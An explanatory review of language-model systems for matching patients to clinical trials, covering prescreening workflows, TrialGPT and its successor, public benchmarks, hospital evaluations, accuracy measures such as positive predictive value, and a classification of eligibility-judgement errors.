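# Language-Model Agents for Matching Patients to Clinical Trials: Accuracy, Errors, Data Standards and Clinician Acceptance

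## How patients are matched to trials and what the software does

A clinical trial tests a drug, device or other intervention on people. Its protocol, the document that sets out how the study runs, lists the conditions for taking part, called eligibility criteria. A patient must meet every inclusion criterion (such as a confirmed diagnosis or a minimum age) and no exclusion criterion (such as pregnancy or kidney failure). Clinical trial matching means comparing these criteria with patients' medical records. For decades, staff did most of this by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have been using large language models (LLMs) for parts of it. These are programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions about a doctor's note.

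Some criteria are much harder to check than others. *Cohort Discovery* (Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LLM-assisted recruitment, classes age and gender as easy because they can be looked up in a table. It classes criteria as hard if they require inference from years of patient history or from statements about what a patient does not have.

### From prescreening to enrolment

Recruitment usually begins with prescreening, a check of existing records against a few key criteria before anyone contacts the patient. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes how clinical research staff in early-phase cancer trials read the records, query databases for missing values and take doubtful cases to a clinician. In the United States, staff need a legal basis for reading the records. The University of Arizona's guidance, *Pre-Screening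 of Potential Subjects* (2024), requires either the patient's authorisation or a waiver from the institutional review board, the committee that oversees research ethics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses "prescreening" more broadly, for everything before the consent form, including a phone call to ask about a diagnosis. But NIH's *Screening for Research Studies* rules out new blood samples and all other research procedures at that stage.

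If the patient looks like a candidate, someone from the trial team contacts them, explains the study and asks for signed consent. Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026) estimate in *From matching to facilitation* that this conversation typically takes 60 to 90 minutes, in clinics that give each patient 15 to 20 minutes. Formal screening follows, with a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans. Guidance from the US drug regulator, FDA's *Screening Tests Prior to Study Enrollment* (1998), requires consent before any procedure done solely to establish eligibility, though investigators may use results that ordinary care has already produced. About a quarter of the patients who reach formal screening fail it, according to studies that Kern cites. The rest can enrol, and the principal investigator, the doctor who leads the trial at that site, is responsible for their eligibility.

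Matching software is used almost entirely for prescreening. A correctly matched patient may still decline to join the trial or be found ineligible after a blood test.

### Why slow recruitment stops trials

Statisticians calculate beforehand how many participants a trial needs, and the results are hard to interpret if too few enrol. A trial that recruits slowly may therefore close without an answer. A September 2025 review, *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, followed 347 randomised trials that ethics committees in four countries had approved in 2016. Investigators discontinued 31.1% of them, most often because of poor recruitment. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* (March 2026) reported that low recruitment was the stated reason in 43.0% of 2,202 heart and circulation trials that stopped early. *Exploring scalable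 assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (April 2026) found that the share was 48% among 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals.

Larger figures deserve more caution. The cardiovascular review also found that 71.3% of the stopped trials had enrolled less than 80% of their target, but a trial that closes early for any reason will tend to fall short. Ghosh and colleagues repeat the common claim that 80% of all trials miss their recruitment deadlines, but its sources date from 2012 to 2019.

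Researchers disagree about whether better matching would fix the problem. Kern argues that the main barrier is finding the right patients, since 55% to 80% of eligible cancer patients who are invited to a trial accept. Yaacov and colleagues, who run trials at a cancer centre in Jerusalem, think matching is no longer the main obstacle. In their experience, enrolment fails later because of travel, paperwork, or alerts that reach teams with no time to act on them. The acceptance figures don't settle the disagreement because they exclude patients whose doctors never mentioned the trial.

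### Two directions of search

A hospital can search for trials that suit a patient or for patients who suit a trial. The patient's own doctor usually wants the patient-to-trial search. SWOG's *TrialMatch* (2026), an announcement from a US cancer research network, describes a tool for this search built by Mednet, an online community for oncologists. Its rollout began in August 2026. The trial-to-patient search serves the trial's investigators, who have one set of criteria and a whole hospital database. In *EC2Seq2Sql*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) translate the written criteria into SQL, a standard language for querying databases, and run the query on the hospital's records. They tried it on liver-cancer patients at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai.

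The consequences of a matching error depend on where the search starts. When it starts from a patient, missing a trial may mean the patient loses a treatment option. The more visible problem in a search that starts from a trial is that staff spend time on patients who turn out not to qualify.

### What the record contains

Both searches depend on the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital patient file. Part of it is structured data, stored in coded fields for items such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values, which ordinary database software can search. The rest is unstructured data, or free text, such as clinic notes and pathology reports. Older matching software handled the coded fields adequately. Language models are attractive because they can also read the free text, which often contains the details needed to decide whether a patient meets a criterion.

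Hospitals also store the same facts in different layouts, a problem that the Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) standard is meant to reduce. FHIR represents clinical information as "typed, linked records", in the words of *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of chart-reading software. Diagnoses and laboratory results, for example, are different types of record, each linked to the patient it concerns. Software written for FHIR can in principle find a fact in the files of any hospital that uses the standard, provided the hospital recorded that fact.

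### One patient through a matching system

Ruth, an invented patient, is 64 and has non-small-cell lung cancer that has spread to her liver. Her coded fields give her age, diagnosis and blood results. A pathology report mentions a mutation in the EGFR gene. A recent note records that the cancer grew while she was taking osimertinib, a drug aimed at that mutation, and adds "no history of interstitial lung disease". Her last brain scan, ten months ago, was clear.

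The system first extracts the facts. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (Morrison, Sushil and Young, 2025) covered 31 studies of LLM matching and found three recurring operations at this stage: picking out medical concepts, mapping different names for a condition to one standard term, and detecting negation. Without negation detection, the system could treat Ruth's note as evidence that she has the lung disease the note rules out.

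The software next retrieves a shortlist of trials, because reading every trial carefully would be slow and expensive. The United States alone has up to about 23,000 active trials. This step and the overall design follow TrialGPT, which Jin, Wang and colleagues built at the NIH and described in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (2024). They tested it mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4, which turns a short written summary of the patient into as many as 32 keywords in order of importance. Two search engines then look up each keyword, the first by matching words and the second by matching meaning. For each keyword and engine, a trial gets 1 / (i × (rank + 20)) points, where i is the keyword's place in the list and rank is the trial's place in the search results. A trial ranked first for Ruth's first keyword gets 1/21 of a point from that engine, and one ranked first for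 her fourth gets 1/84. TrialGPT adds up each trial's points and shortlists the trials with the highest totals. In tests, this method kept at least 90% of the relevant trials while shortlisting only 5.5% of the collection.

The model then judges each criterion. For one invented trial on the shortlist, Ruth's results might look like this:

| Criterion | Evidence in the record | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
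| Inclusion: aged 18 or over | Coded date of birth | Met |
| Inclusion: lung cancer with an EGFR mutation | Pathology report | Met |
| Inclusion: cancer grew on a third-generation EGFR inhibitor | Note about osimertinib | Met, if the model knows that osimertinib is one |
| Exclusion: history of interstitial lung disease | "No history" in the note | Not met |
| Exclusion: untreated brain metastases | Clear scan, ten months old | Unknown |

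TrialGPT's labels are slightly finer, with "not enough information" and "not applicable" as separate answers. It instructs GPT-4 to write a rationale, then list the sentences in the patient summary that are relevant to the criterion, then give the label. A reviewer can check the rationale against the listed sentences.

The software must now combine the five judgements into one. Under the strict logical rule given by Ghosh and colleagues, a patient who meets any exclusion criterion is ineligible, a trial is irrelevant if the patient fails any inclusion criterion, and otherwise the patient is eligible. The rule needs yes-or-no answers, but the answer on Ruth's brain scan is unknown. She is eligible if the software reads "unknown" as "no" and ineligible if it reads it as "yes". Kern's TrialTriage avoids this choice by classing such cases as ambiguous and emailing the investigator for the missing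 fact. Morrison and colleagues note that requiring a perfect score shuts out many patients who could in practice still qualify. One study in their review got better results by giving the important criteria more weight.

TrialGPT computes scores for ranking trials instead of applying the strict rule. It calculates the percentage of criteria with each label, and GPT-4 also uses all the criterion judgements to rate the trial's relevance from 0 to 100 and the patient's eligibility from −100 to 100. For excluding ineligible trials, a combination of these scores achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

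Finally, a person reads the ranked list. Ruth's reviewer would see a promising trial with one gap in the evidence. If her oncologist wants a new brain scan anyway because the cancer has grown, the trial team can use the result, but Ruth must consent first to any scan that would serve only the trial.

### How good the original TrialGPT was

Later papers repeatedly cite the 87.3% accuracy that GPT-4 achieved on single criteria in the 2024 paper. Three physicians checked its answers on 1,015 patient-criterion pairs and agreed on the correct label for each. Measured against those labels, the physicians' individual answers were 88.7% to 90.0% accurate. The system worked from short case descriptions, which averaged 89 words in the collection that supplied the sample. Jin and colleagues did not test it on full hospital records.

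The 87.3% figure is the share of individual criteria that the system labeled correctly, and its accuracy on whole trials is lower. The sample had about ten criteria per trial, so if errors were independent, all ten labels would be correct only about a quarter of the time. That estimate is too low for trial verdicts, because errors cluster and many of them don't change the verdict. Ghosh and colleagues cite a different system, tested on stroke trials, that scored 0.91 on single criteria and 0.81 on whole trials (on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect).

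The other number, a 42.6% saving in screening time, comes from a test with two doctors, six cancer trials and six partly invented patients. For each of the 36 patient-trial pairs, one doctor worked with TrialGPT's output and the other without it. The doctors averaged 33 and 38 seconds a pair with the output, and 58 and 65 seconds without. Accuracy was 97.2% with the output and 91.7% without, a difference of two answers out of 36. The saving was consistent across patients and trials, but the doctors were reading prepared summaries, and much of the work in real prescreening is finding the facts.

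### Agents and fixed pipelines

Many of these systems are called agents, but the term covers two different designs. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out each one, from agents, in which the model chooses its own next step and which tools to use. By this definition TrialGPT is a workflow, although *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* calls its three modules "a trio of agents". Yang and colleagues use "LLM agents" in their title for a pipeline of two fixed stages. TrialTriage has a component named "AI Agent", but it only converts investigators' email replies into data, and fixed rules do the classifying.

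Some existing systems are agents in the narrower sense. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) gives a model 22 tools, 16 of them for searching health records, which it can use in any order. *Reasoning-Guided Retrieval Improves Oncology Trial Eligibility Matching From Clinical Notes*, an abstract from the company Tempus, describes an agent that checks eligibility for lung-cancer trials by searching a patient's notes up to eight times, rewording its query based on the results. If such an agent found no recent brain scan among Ruth's imaging reports, it might then look for one in a letter from another hospital, whereas a fixed pipeline would search only the places its programmers had specified.

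This freedom makes a system more expensive and less predictable, and an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. In *ClinAgent*, Vaccarella, Cantini and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about trial registries. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, the most efficient of the three model set-ups they tried, only 56% of tool calls worked at the first attempt, though the agent recovered from most of the failures. Comparisons of matching systems often use "matching agent" for any system in which a language model carries out several of the steps, so it's worth checking which design produced a result.

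### Measuring a match, and deciding what counts as one

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 patients for one trial and 50 of them are eligible. The software flags 45 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 who are ineligible. Its sensitivity, the share of eligible patients it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of ineligible patients it rejects, is also 90%. But its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are eligible, is only 45 out of 140, or 32%, so about two thirds of the patients staff follow up can't join the trial. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem because software that flagged nobody would be right about 95% of the patients. Some papers call positive predictive value "precision", including *Assessment of Zero-Shot Large Language Model (LLM) Assisted Clinical Trial Matching Processes* (Weng, Yalamaddi and colleagues, 2026).

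All three measures need a reference standard, the set of answers that counts as correct. Experts can build one by judging either whether the patient is eligible under the protocol or whether a clinician would recommend the trial. Ruth may qualify for a study that only tests a new scanning method, or for a trial of a drug that looks weaker than the standard treatment she has yet to try. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a successor to TrialGPT called TrialGPT 2.0, labels such trials "eligible but not recommended". The clinicians in that study also decided against recommending eligible trials when a patient was too frail for an intensive regimen, or when the evidence linking the drug to the patient's mutation was weak.

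A system's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether reviewers are asked which trials a patient is eligible for or which they would recommend. Specialists at a Chicago cancer centre judged 339 trials that the new system had proposed for their patients. They found the patient eligible for 327 of them but thought only 45 worth recommending, so the positive predictive value was 96% for eligibility and 13% for recommendation. The second figure is lower partly because the specialists chose only a few trials for each patient.

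## Accuracy on public benchmarks and past patients' records

Privacy rules make hospital records hard to share, so researchers often test matching systems on public datasets instead. Of the 31 studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, 16 used synthetic data, 14 used data from real patients and one used both. A correct answer means something different in each of the main public datasets:

| Dataset | Patients | What systems compare them with | Labels |
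|---|---|---|---|
| n2c2 2018 | Notes on 288 real patients | 13 fixed eligibility criteria | Met; not met |
| SIGIR 2016 | 60 short case reports | Trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov | Would not refer; would consider referring; highly likely to refer |
| TREC 2021 and 2022 | 75 and 50 invented patients | Trials in ClinicalTrials.gov | Not relevant; excluded; eligible |
| NIH-TrialBench (2026) | 126 invented patients | 1,373 trials at the NIH's research hospital | One intended trial per patient, plus clinicians' verdicts on top-ranked trials |

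The n2c2 data come from a 2018 competition, the National NLP Clinical Challenges. Entrants' software had to read a patient's notes from several visits and decide whether the patient met criteria such as a heart attack in the past six months. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* (Spasic, Krzeminski and colleagues, 2019) explains that many criteria are too complex to turn directly into a database query, so someone has to read the notes. The best entries used hand-written rules, alone or in hybrid systems, according to *Implementation of a Cohort Retrieval System for Clinical Data Repositories*. The competition used the same 13 criteria for every patient, so a high score doesn't show that a system could pick a suitable trial out of hundreds.

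Koopman and Zuccon (2016) built the SIGIR collection, named after an information retrieval conference, to test search engines that look for trials using a patient's case report as the query. Its labels indicate whether the patient would be referred to a trial, and the middle label covers uncertain cases.

TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a long-running series of search competitions. The clinical trials track of TREC (2021) used patient descriptions of five to ten sentences that imitate a hospital admission note. The organisers left out coded fields because researchers had already studied them more thoroughly. A trial counts as "excluded" if the patient is explicitly barred from it, and as "not relevant" if the description doesn't contain enough information to qualify the patient.

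Physicians judged only the trials that the competing systems had ranked near the top, about 480 per patient in 2021 and 710 in 2022, because they could not judge every trial in the registry for every patient. An eligible trial that no competing system ranked highly therefore has no label. Some researchers count unlabelled trials as wrong answers, which penalises a new system for finding eligible trials that earlier systems missed. Others drop unlabelled trials, so the test measures only how well a system sorts trials that earlier systems had already found.

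Morrison and colleagues warn that a language model may have memorised a public test set during training. They also point to a study in which a system was tuned on the 2021 and 2022 TREC data and tested on the 2023 set, which reuses some earlier material.

### Relevant trials that exclude the patient

Suppose a trial recruits people with EGFR-mutated lung cancer who have never taken osimertinib. Ruth has taken the drug, so she can't join, but a search engine would probably rank the trial highly because it matches most of the important words in her record. TREC labels trials like this one "excluded".

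Some common scores still give half marks to a trial that excludes the patient. TREC's *2021 Clinical Trials Track* (2022) codes not relevant as 0, excluded as 1 and eligible as 2. To calculate precision at ten, Fang and colleagues add up the codes of the ten top-ranked trials and divide by 20, the maximum. Ten trials that all exclude the patient therefore score 0.5, the same as five she could join and five unrelated ones. The half mark makes more sense on the SIGIR data, where a code of 1 means a judge would consider referring the patient.

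Other scores give credit only for eligible trials. Mean reciprocal rank, for example, is 1 divided by the position of the first eligible trial, averaged over all patients. If the first trial a patient could join is fourth on the list, that patient contributes 0.25. These scores are the first ones to check when assessing whether a system matches patients on eligibility and not just topic.

### How TrialGPT 2.0 works

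Fang and colleagues published TrialGPT 2.0 in September 2026. It needs a patient description, a list of trials that the clinic might use, and a matching policy. The policy sets out local priorities, such as preferring treatment trials to patient registries. It can move a trial up or down the list but can't override an explicit eligibility criterion. Policies differ a good deal between sites. The University of Illinois policy has detailed instructions for counting a patient's previous lines of treatment. The NIH's patient recruitment office works from brief notes of phone calls, so its policy only screens out clear mismatches.

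If the list has more than 1,500 trials, the software first shortens it with the original TrialGPT's search, which matches both words and meaning. Otherwise the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, assesses every trial. The new system considers a trial's criteria together and gives a single assessment, whereas the original judged them one by one. This change made the new system 3.2 times as fast as the original on the SIGIR and TREC data when both used the same model.

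For each trial, the system lists the reasons for and against eligibility, the missing information and a rationale. It gives a fit score from 0 to 100 and a confidence estimate from 0 to 1. A fit score above 90 puts the trial in the "Highly Recommended" category, 80 to 90 makes it a "Possible Match", and anything lower is "Low Fit". Missing facts that screening could supply lower the confidence estimate but not the fit score. Ruth's brain scan is ten months old, so her trial would still appear near the top of the list, but with a lower confidence estimate. Since confidence affects the ranking only when two fit scores are equal, reviewers need to look at both numbers.

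To check that the scores respond to facts that affect eligibility, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.4, change one fact in a patient's description so that the patient no longer qualified. They tried 50 edits for each of eight kinds of fact, including diagnosis, mutation and previous treatment. The fit score fell markedly for all eight. This is reassuring, but the researchers kept only edits that made the patient clearly incompatible with the trial, and real notes are often less clear.

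### Finding the intended trial

On the SIGIR and TREC data, TrialGPT 2.0 beat the original on every ranking score when both used GPT-4.1. Averaged over the three collections, precision at ten rose by 4.5% and mean reciprocal rank by 9.8%, both in relative terms. Mean reciprocal rank ignores excluded trials, so its larger gain would be expected if the new version is better at recognising exclusions, although percentage gains on different scores aren't strictly comparable.

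NIH-TrialBench is a harder test because the system must search a whole hospital's portfolio. Twenty-four investigators from 11 NIH institutes and centres each took real NIH trials and wrote short descriptions of invented patients who would suit them. The main measure, Recall@10, is the share of patients whose intended trial appears among the system's first ten. Fang and colleagues calculated it for each institute and averaged the 11 results:

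| System | Recall@10 |
|---|---|
| TrialGPT 2.0 (GPT-4.1) | 70% |
| TrialGPT 1.0 | 54% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking | 43% |
| Gemini-3.5 Flash, extended thinking | 21% |

In May 2026 the researchers entered each description into the two chatbots' ordinary web interfaces and told them to search the NIH's online registry and return ten trial numbers. TrialGPT 2.0 already had all 1,373 trials in its own files, but a chatbot could fail by searching the website badly, even if it would have judged the right trial correctly. The 16-point gain over the original TrialGPT is better evidence than the chatbot comparison that the redesign helped.

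A patient may suit several trials, so missing the intended one isn't always a mistake. When clinicians reviewed up to ten of the "Highly Recommended" trials for each invented patient, they found at least one worth recommending for 95% of patients, and the top-ranked trial was worth recommending for 63%. The 70% figure therefore probably understates how often the list would be useful. But the investigators wrote each description with a particular trial in mind, so it is more likely than an ordinary referral letter to mention the facts that the trial's criteria require.

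### Top-ranked results for 188 real patients

Fang and colleagues then ran the system on past cases from four organisations:

| Source of cases | Cases | Average length in words | Trials on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH patient recruitment office | 19 | 22 | 1,373 |
| Cholangiocarcinoma Foundation, a patient charity | 10 | 33 | 649 |
| University of Illinois Cancer Center | 15 | 194 | 1,871 |
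| UPMC Hillman Cancer Center, radiation oncology | 144 | 987 | 17 |

Clinicians reviewed up to ten "Highly Recommended" trials per patient. They would recommend the top-ranked trial in 88% of cases and at least one of the top ten in 91%. Across the top ten, they considered 87% of the trials suitable for an eligible patient and would recommend 83%.

These are good results, but they come mostly from one easy setting. More than three quarters of the patients were from UPMC, where the system had only 17 hand-picked trials to choose from. If it succeeded for every UPMC patient, the overall 91% would mean it succeeded for only about 61% of patients at the other three sites. Clinicians also reviewed far fewer trials than "top ten" suggests. They saw 440 patient-trial pairs, or between two and three trials per patient.

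The short list from UPMC may also explain why eligibility and recommendation matched so closely here. Clinicians had already selected those 17 trials as suitable for their clinic. In the later tumour-board study in Chicago, which used a list of nearly 1,900 trials, most of the system's eligible suggestions were not worth recommending.

Another problem is that nobody checked the trials the system ranked low. A case counted as a success if the system found one acceptable trial, even if it missed a better one. Fang and colleagues say that the 91% should not be read as recall, the share of all suitable trials that the system found. Measuring recall requires someone to judge every trial on the list, as clinicians at the National Cancer Institute did for 100 patients and nine trials. The system tested there gave its top category to 103 of the 118 patient-trial pairs that belonged in it.

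### One trial at a Texas hospital

Tests on fuller hospital records are harder to summarise. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, pooled earlier results and estimated a sensitivity of 0.91 for AI patient screening. But their search ended in June 2024, and most of the tools they covered used older kinds of machine learning, so individual studies are more informative about language models.

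Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted the original TrialGPT for UT Health San Antonio. They reversed the direction of search, so that the software looked for patients to join one trial, and replaced GPT-4 with Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model from 2023. The hospital could run this model on its own computers, so no patient data left the building. The software read the progress notes from 308 visits by 149 patients of one specialist. Two reviewers independently judged whether each patient was eligible, and the principal investigator, who was also the patients' doctor, resolved disagreements.

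Eleven of the 149 patients were eligible. The system found nine of them and missed two, and it wrongly flagged three of the 138 ineligible patients. Its sensitivity was 81.8% (9 of 11), its specificity 97.8% (135 of 138) and its positive predictive value 75.0% (9 of 12).

There were only 11 eligible patients, so finding one more of them would have raised the sensitivity to 91%, and finding one fewer would have lowered it to 73%. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 95%. Both missed patients scored about 1.7, just under the cut-off of 2. A lower cut-off would have caught them, but the hospital would need to test it on new patients, because a cut-off chosen after seeing the results will look good on the patients used to choose it.

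The researchers also compared TrialGPT with a trial screener who read the notes by hand, using the 55 patients to whom TrialGPT had given a score of at least 1. This subset happened to include all 11 eligible patients, so selecting patients by TrialGPT's own scores did not inflate its sensitivity by leaving out any it had missed. The screener found four of the eligible patients and raised one false alarm, while TrialGPT found nine and raised three. The comparison rests on one screener and one trial.

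### What happens when eligible patients are rare

About 7% of the San Antonio patients were eligible, because they all came from a specialist who treated the right kind of illness. A search of a whole hospital would usually find a much smaller share. The positive predictive value depends heavily on this share, which statisticians call the prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

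Suppose staff run the San Antonio system on 10,000 patients, of whom 1%, or 100, are eligible. At a sensitivity of 81.8%, it finds about 82 of them. At a specificity of 97.8%, it also flags 2.2% of the 9,900 ineligible patients, or about 218. Staff then have about 300 patients to check, of whom about 82 are eligible. The positive predictive value has dropped from 75% to about 27%, although the sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

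Even the 27% is uncertain. The confidence interval for specificity runs from 93.8% to 99.3%, which corresponds to positive predictive values of 12% to 54%. Results may be better in practice, because most patients in a general hospital have nothing resembling the disease in question, and software should reject them more easily than the specialist's patients. Still, a staffing plan based on the published 75% could be far off. A list with 27% eligible patients may be well worth having if the alternative is reading 10,000 records.

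### Pancreatic cancer and three models

In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, Claessens, Simon and colleagues (2026) tested three models at a cancer centre in Nancy, France. The study, PANCR-AI, covered 85 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer and 12 trials open at various times between 2018 and 2023. The researchers paired each patient with the trials open at the time, which gave 341 pairs. Two oncologists judged each pair without seeing each other's answers, and a third settled disagreements. The models and the oncologists read the same document, a report prepared for the meeting where specialists discussed the patient's treatment.

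| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 83.9% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 92.2% | 92.6% |

Surprisingly, the smallest model did best. Its specificity was as high as the others', so it wasn't simply calling more patients eligible. Claessens and colleagues suggest that it was better at French, which is possible, but they tested only one prompt and one hospital's reports. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the 341 pairs as independent when each patient appears in about four of them. The headings for missed patients and false alarms seem to be swapped in the paper's main results table, since the stated sensitivities match the counts only if GPT-4.5 missed 29 eligible pairs and wrongly accepted 13.

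The task was easier than deciding whether a patient could really enter a trial. The researchers removed criteria on laboratory samples, life expectancy, contraception and consent, because the reports lacked that information. For one trial this left only 31% of the inclusion criteria. If a report didn't settle one of the remaining criteria, they assumed it didn't rule the patient out. As a result, 180 of the 341 pairs, or 53%, counted as eligible.

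That rule is sensible for prescreening, where staff can look up missing facts later, but it makes the positive predictive value look high. Mistral's was 93%, calculated from the counts, but it would be about 11% at 1% prevalence with the same sensitivity and specificity. The models also made more errors on longer criteria.

### Sending the hard cases to a person

Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues (2025) describe MSK-MATCH, a system that settles the clearer cases and passes the rest to staff, in *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*. It combines a language model with a collection of information about cancer trials and retrieves passages from the patient's record to support each answer. They tested it at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York on past records of 731 patients and six breast cancer trials.

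MSK-MATCH resolved 61.9% of cases automatically and sent the other 38.1% for human review. With that review included, accuracy was 98.6%, sensitivity 98.4% and specificity 98.7%. The combined process did at least as well as people or the software alone. These are the best figures of any hospital test discussed here, but they measure software and staff together, so comparing them with the San Antonio or Nancy results doesn't show which model is better.

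For the cases that people reviewed, a form pre-filled with the system's explanations cut review time from 20 minutes to 43 seconds per case. At those rates, screening 1,000 cases would take less than five hours of staff time, compared with over 330 hours by hand. The average cost was $0.96 per patient-trial pair.

The time saved depends on trusting the software's reading of the record. The 731 patients had 88,518 documents, about 121 each, which is too many to check in 43 seconds. A reviewer can see whether a quoted passage supports the answer but would probably not notice that the software had overlooked a different document. Nobody reviews the 61.9% that the software settles alone. The high overall accuracy suggests that such errors were uncommon for these six trials, but a hospital with different notes would need to check a sample of the automatic decisions before relying on them.

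### Two tests by companies

The largest study in this group, with 3,804 patients, examined a platform sold by Massive Bio, a company that matches cancer patients with trials. The company announced the study in April 2026, and its co-founder and chief medical AI officer, Arturo Loaiza-Bonilla, is the lead author. The platform uses several language-model agents to extract facts from records. It then checks these facts against a knowledge graph, a database of linked medical concepts, and applies fixed logical rules to decide eligibility.

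Unlike the other hospital tests in this section, the study was prospective, screening patients as they came in over 12 months. Two oncologists supplied the reference answers. The platform scored 0.82 on F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. GPT-4 scored 0.47 with a plain prompt and 0.67 when told to reason step by step. The researchers conclude that both the knowledge graph and the division of work among agents helped, since performance fell when they removed either. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so beating it is weak evidence of how the platform would compare with a newer model.

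The platform proposed 23,912 patient-trial pairs, and oncologists confirmed 17,912 of them, about 75%. The median time per patient fell from 120 minutes to 30, half of which was automatic processing. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review from a neighbouring field, considers these results evidence that the approach is workable but notes that the study did not measure whether patients benefited.

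Tempus, which also sells trial-matching services, ran a smaller test with a more useful comparison. *Reasoning-Guided Retrieval Improves Oncology Trial Eligibility Matching From Clinical Notes* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with two ways of searching lung-cancer patients' notes. A fixed pipeline retrieved the passages most similar to the question, while the company's agent could reword its query and search again. Both could read at most 64 passages, so the agent's advantage did not come from a higher limit.

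Across 618 eligibility questions, the agent was more accurate than the other method, scoring 80% against 68% for a study of stage III cancer and 84% against 77% for a study of metastatic cancer. When the task was only to find a mutation or similar marker, both methods were 95% to 96% accurate. These results fit the idea that repeated searching helps when the evidence is scattered through the notes but is unnecessary when one report contains the answer.

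In the stage III study, the agent raised sensitivity from 69% to 84% and F1 from 79% to 88%. By the standard definitions, these figures are consistent with the reported accuracy only if more than four fifths of the patients were eligible, so a program that called everyone eligible would have been more accurate than either method. The comparison is still good evidence that the agent finds more of the eligible patients than the other method does. It provides much less evidence about how well the agent would reject ineligible patients, who make up most of a hospital's patients.

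### When the reference standard is wrong

All these scores are accurate only if the reference answers are right. Experts sometimes disagree on the answers, though the two oncologists in Nancy seldom did. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. When experts disagree, a model that matches one of them may be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

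The experts may also have information that the software lacks. In San Antonio, the doctor who settled disagreements knew the patients personally. If a decision depended on something the doctor remembered but hadn't written down, no system reading the notes could have got it right. When experts see only the same short report as the model, as in Nancy, both may miss a disqualifying fact elsewhere in the record, and the model's error then counts as correct because it matches the experts' answer.

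Some researchers use the trial a patient entered as the correct answer. *TrialMatchAI* (2025) describes a test on 52 people with metastatic cancer at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, where the correct trials were those to which doctors had allocated them. This method reflects real decisions, but a patient can usually enter only one treatment trial at a time, so other suitable trials count as mistakes. And because every patient in the test had a trial, the test can't measure how often the system would suggest one to somebody who had no good option.

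Agreement between models is an even weaker standard. In *Evaluation of large language models for automated clinical trial matching in oncology*, Desai, McNeeley and colleagues (2026) put 19 common eligibility questions to six publicly downloadable models. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss agreed closely on clearly documented facts (kappa above 0.8). These two models come from the same developer and may well make the same mistakes, so comparing their answers is mainly useful for finding disagreements, where at least one model must be wrong.

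## How eligibility judgements go wrong

Accuracy scores measure how often a system is wrong. Finding out why requires reading each wrong answer alongside the criterion and the patient's record. Researchers who did this had used overlapping names for the same mistakes, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed a common classification in their 2025 survey.

An information isolation error occurs when the model misses or misreads a fact in the record or the criterion, such as a diagnosis, a measurement, a date or a negation. A reasoning error occurs when the model identifies the facts correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, perhaps because it lacks medical knowledge or ignores something plainly stated in the record. Reasoning errors include premature decisions, where the model gives a definite answer even though the information it needs is missing. An inconsistency error occurs when the model's answer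 doesn't follow from its own explanation.

The table gives examples from two studies. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 2,048 questions about individual patients and described eight cases in detail. The two models were Qwen Flash, a general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and JEV, a model from a company called TypeSafe that picks one of the permitted answers and writes no explanation. *Smart Trial* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran seven older open models on Reddit posts about colon and prostate cancer. The last row comes from *Smart Trial* and the others from the JEV study.

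| Error | Criterion | Record | Wrong answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information isolation (negation) | Chest pain | Chest pain is in a list of symptoms the patient denies | Met | Not met |
| Information isolation or reasoning (number) | Sodium above a set level | Both sodium results are below it | Met | Not met |
| Reasoning (ignored context) | Bleeding tendency or blood disorder | Abnormal platelet count, which a later entry calls a likely error | Met | Not met |
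| Reasoning (missed inference) | Symptoms of pancreatitis shortly before admission | Symptoms began several days before the patient first went to hospital | Not enough information | Met |
| Reasoning (premature decision) | Cancer | Suspicious scan, no confirmed diagnosis | Met | Not enough information |
| Inconsistency | Recent bowel-cancer diagnosis, with surgery planned | The writer's father has colon cancer, and the post doesn't mention a diagnosis of the writer's own | No | Unknown |

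Sorting errors this way involves some guesswork because a wrong label doesn't show which step failed. In the sodium case, for example, Qwen may have misread the numbers or compared them wrongly. Neither model was better in every case, since Qwen missed the denial of chest pain and JEV missed the correction to the platelet count. He and colleagues chose the cases after seeing the answers, so the table doesn't show how common each error is.

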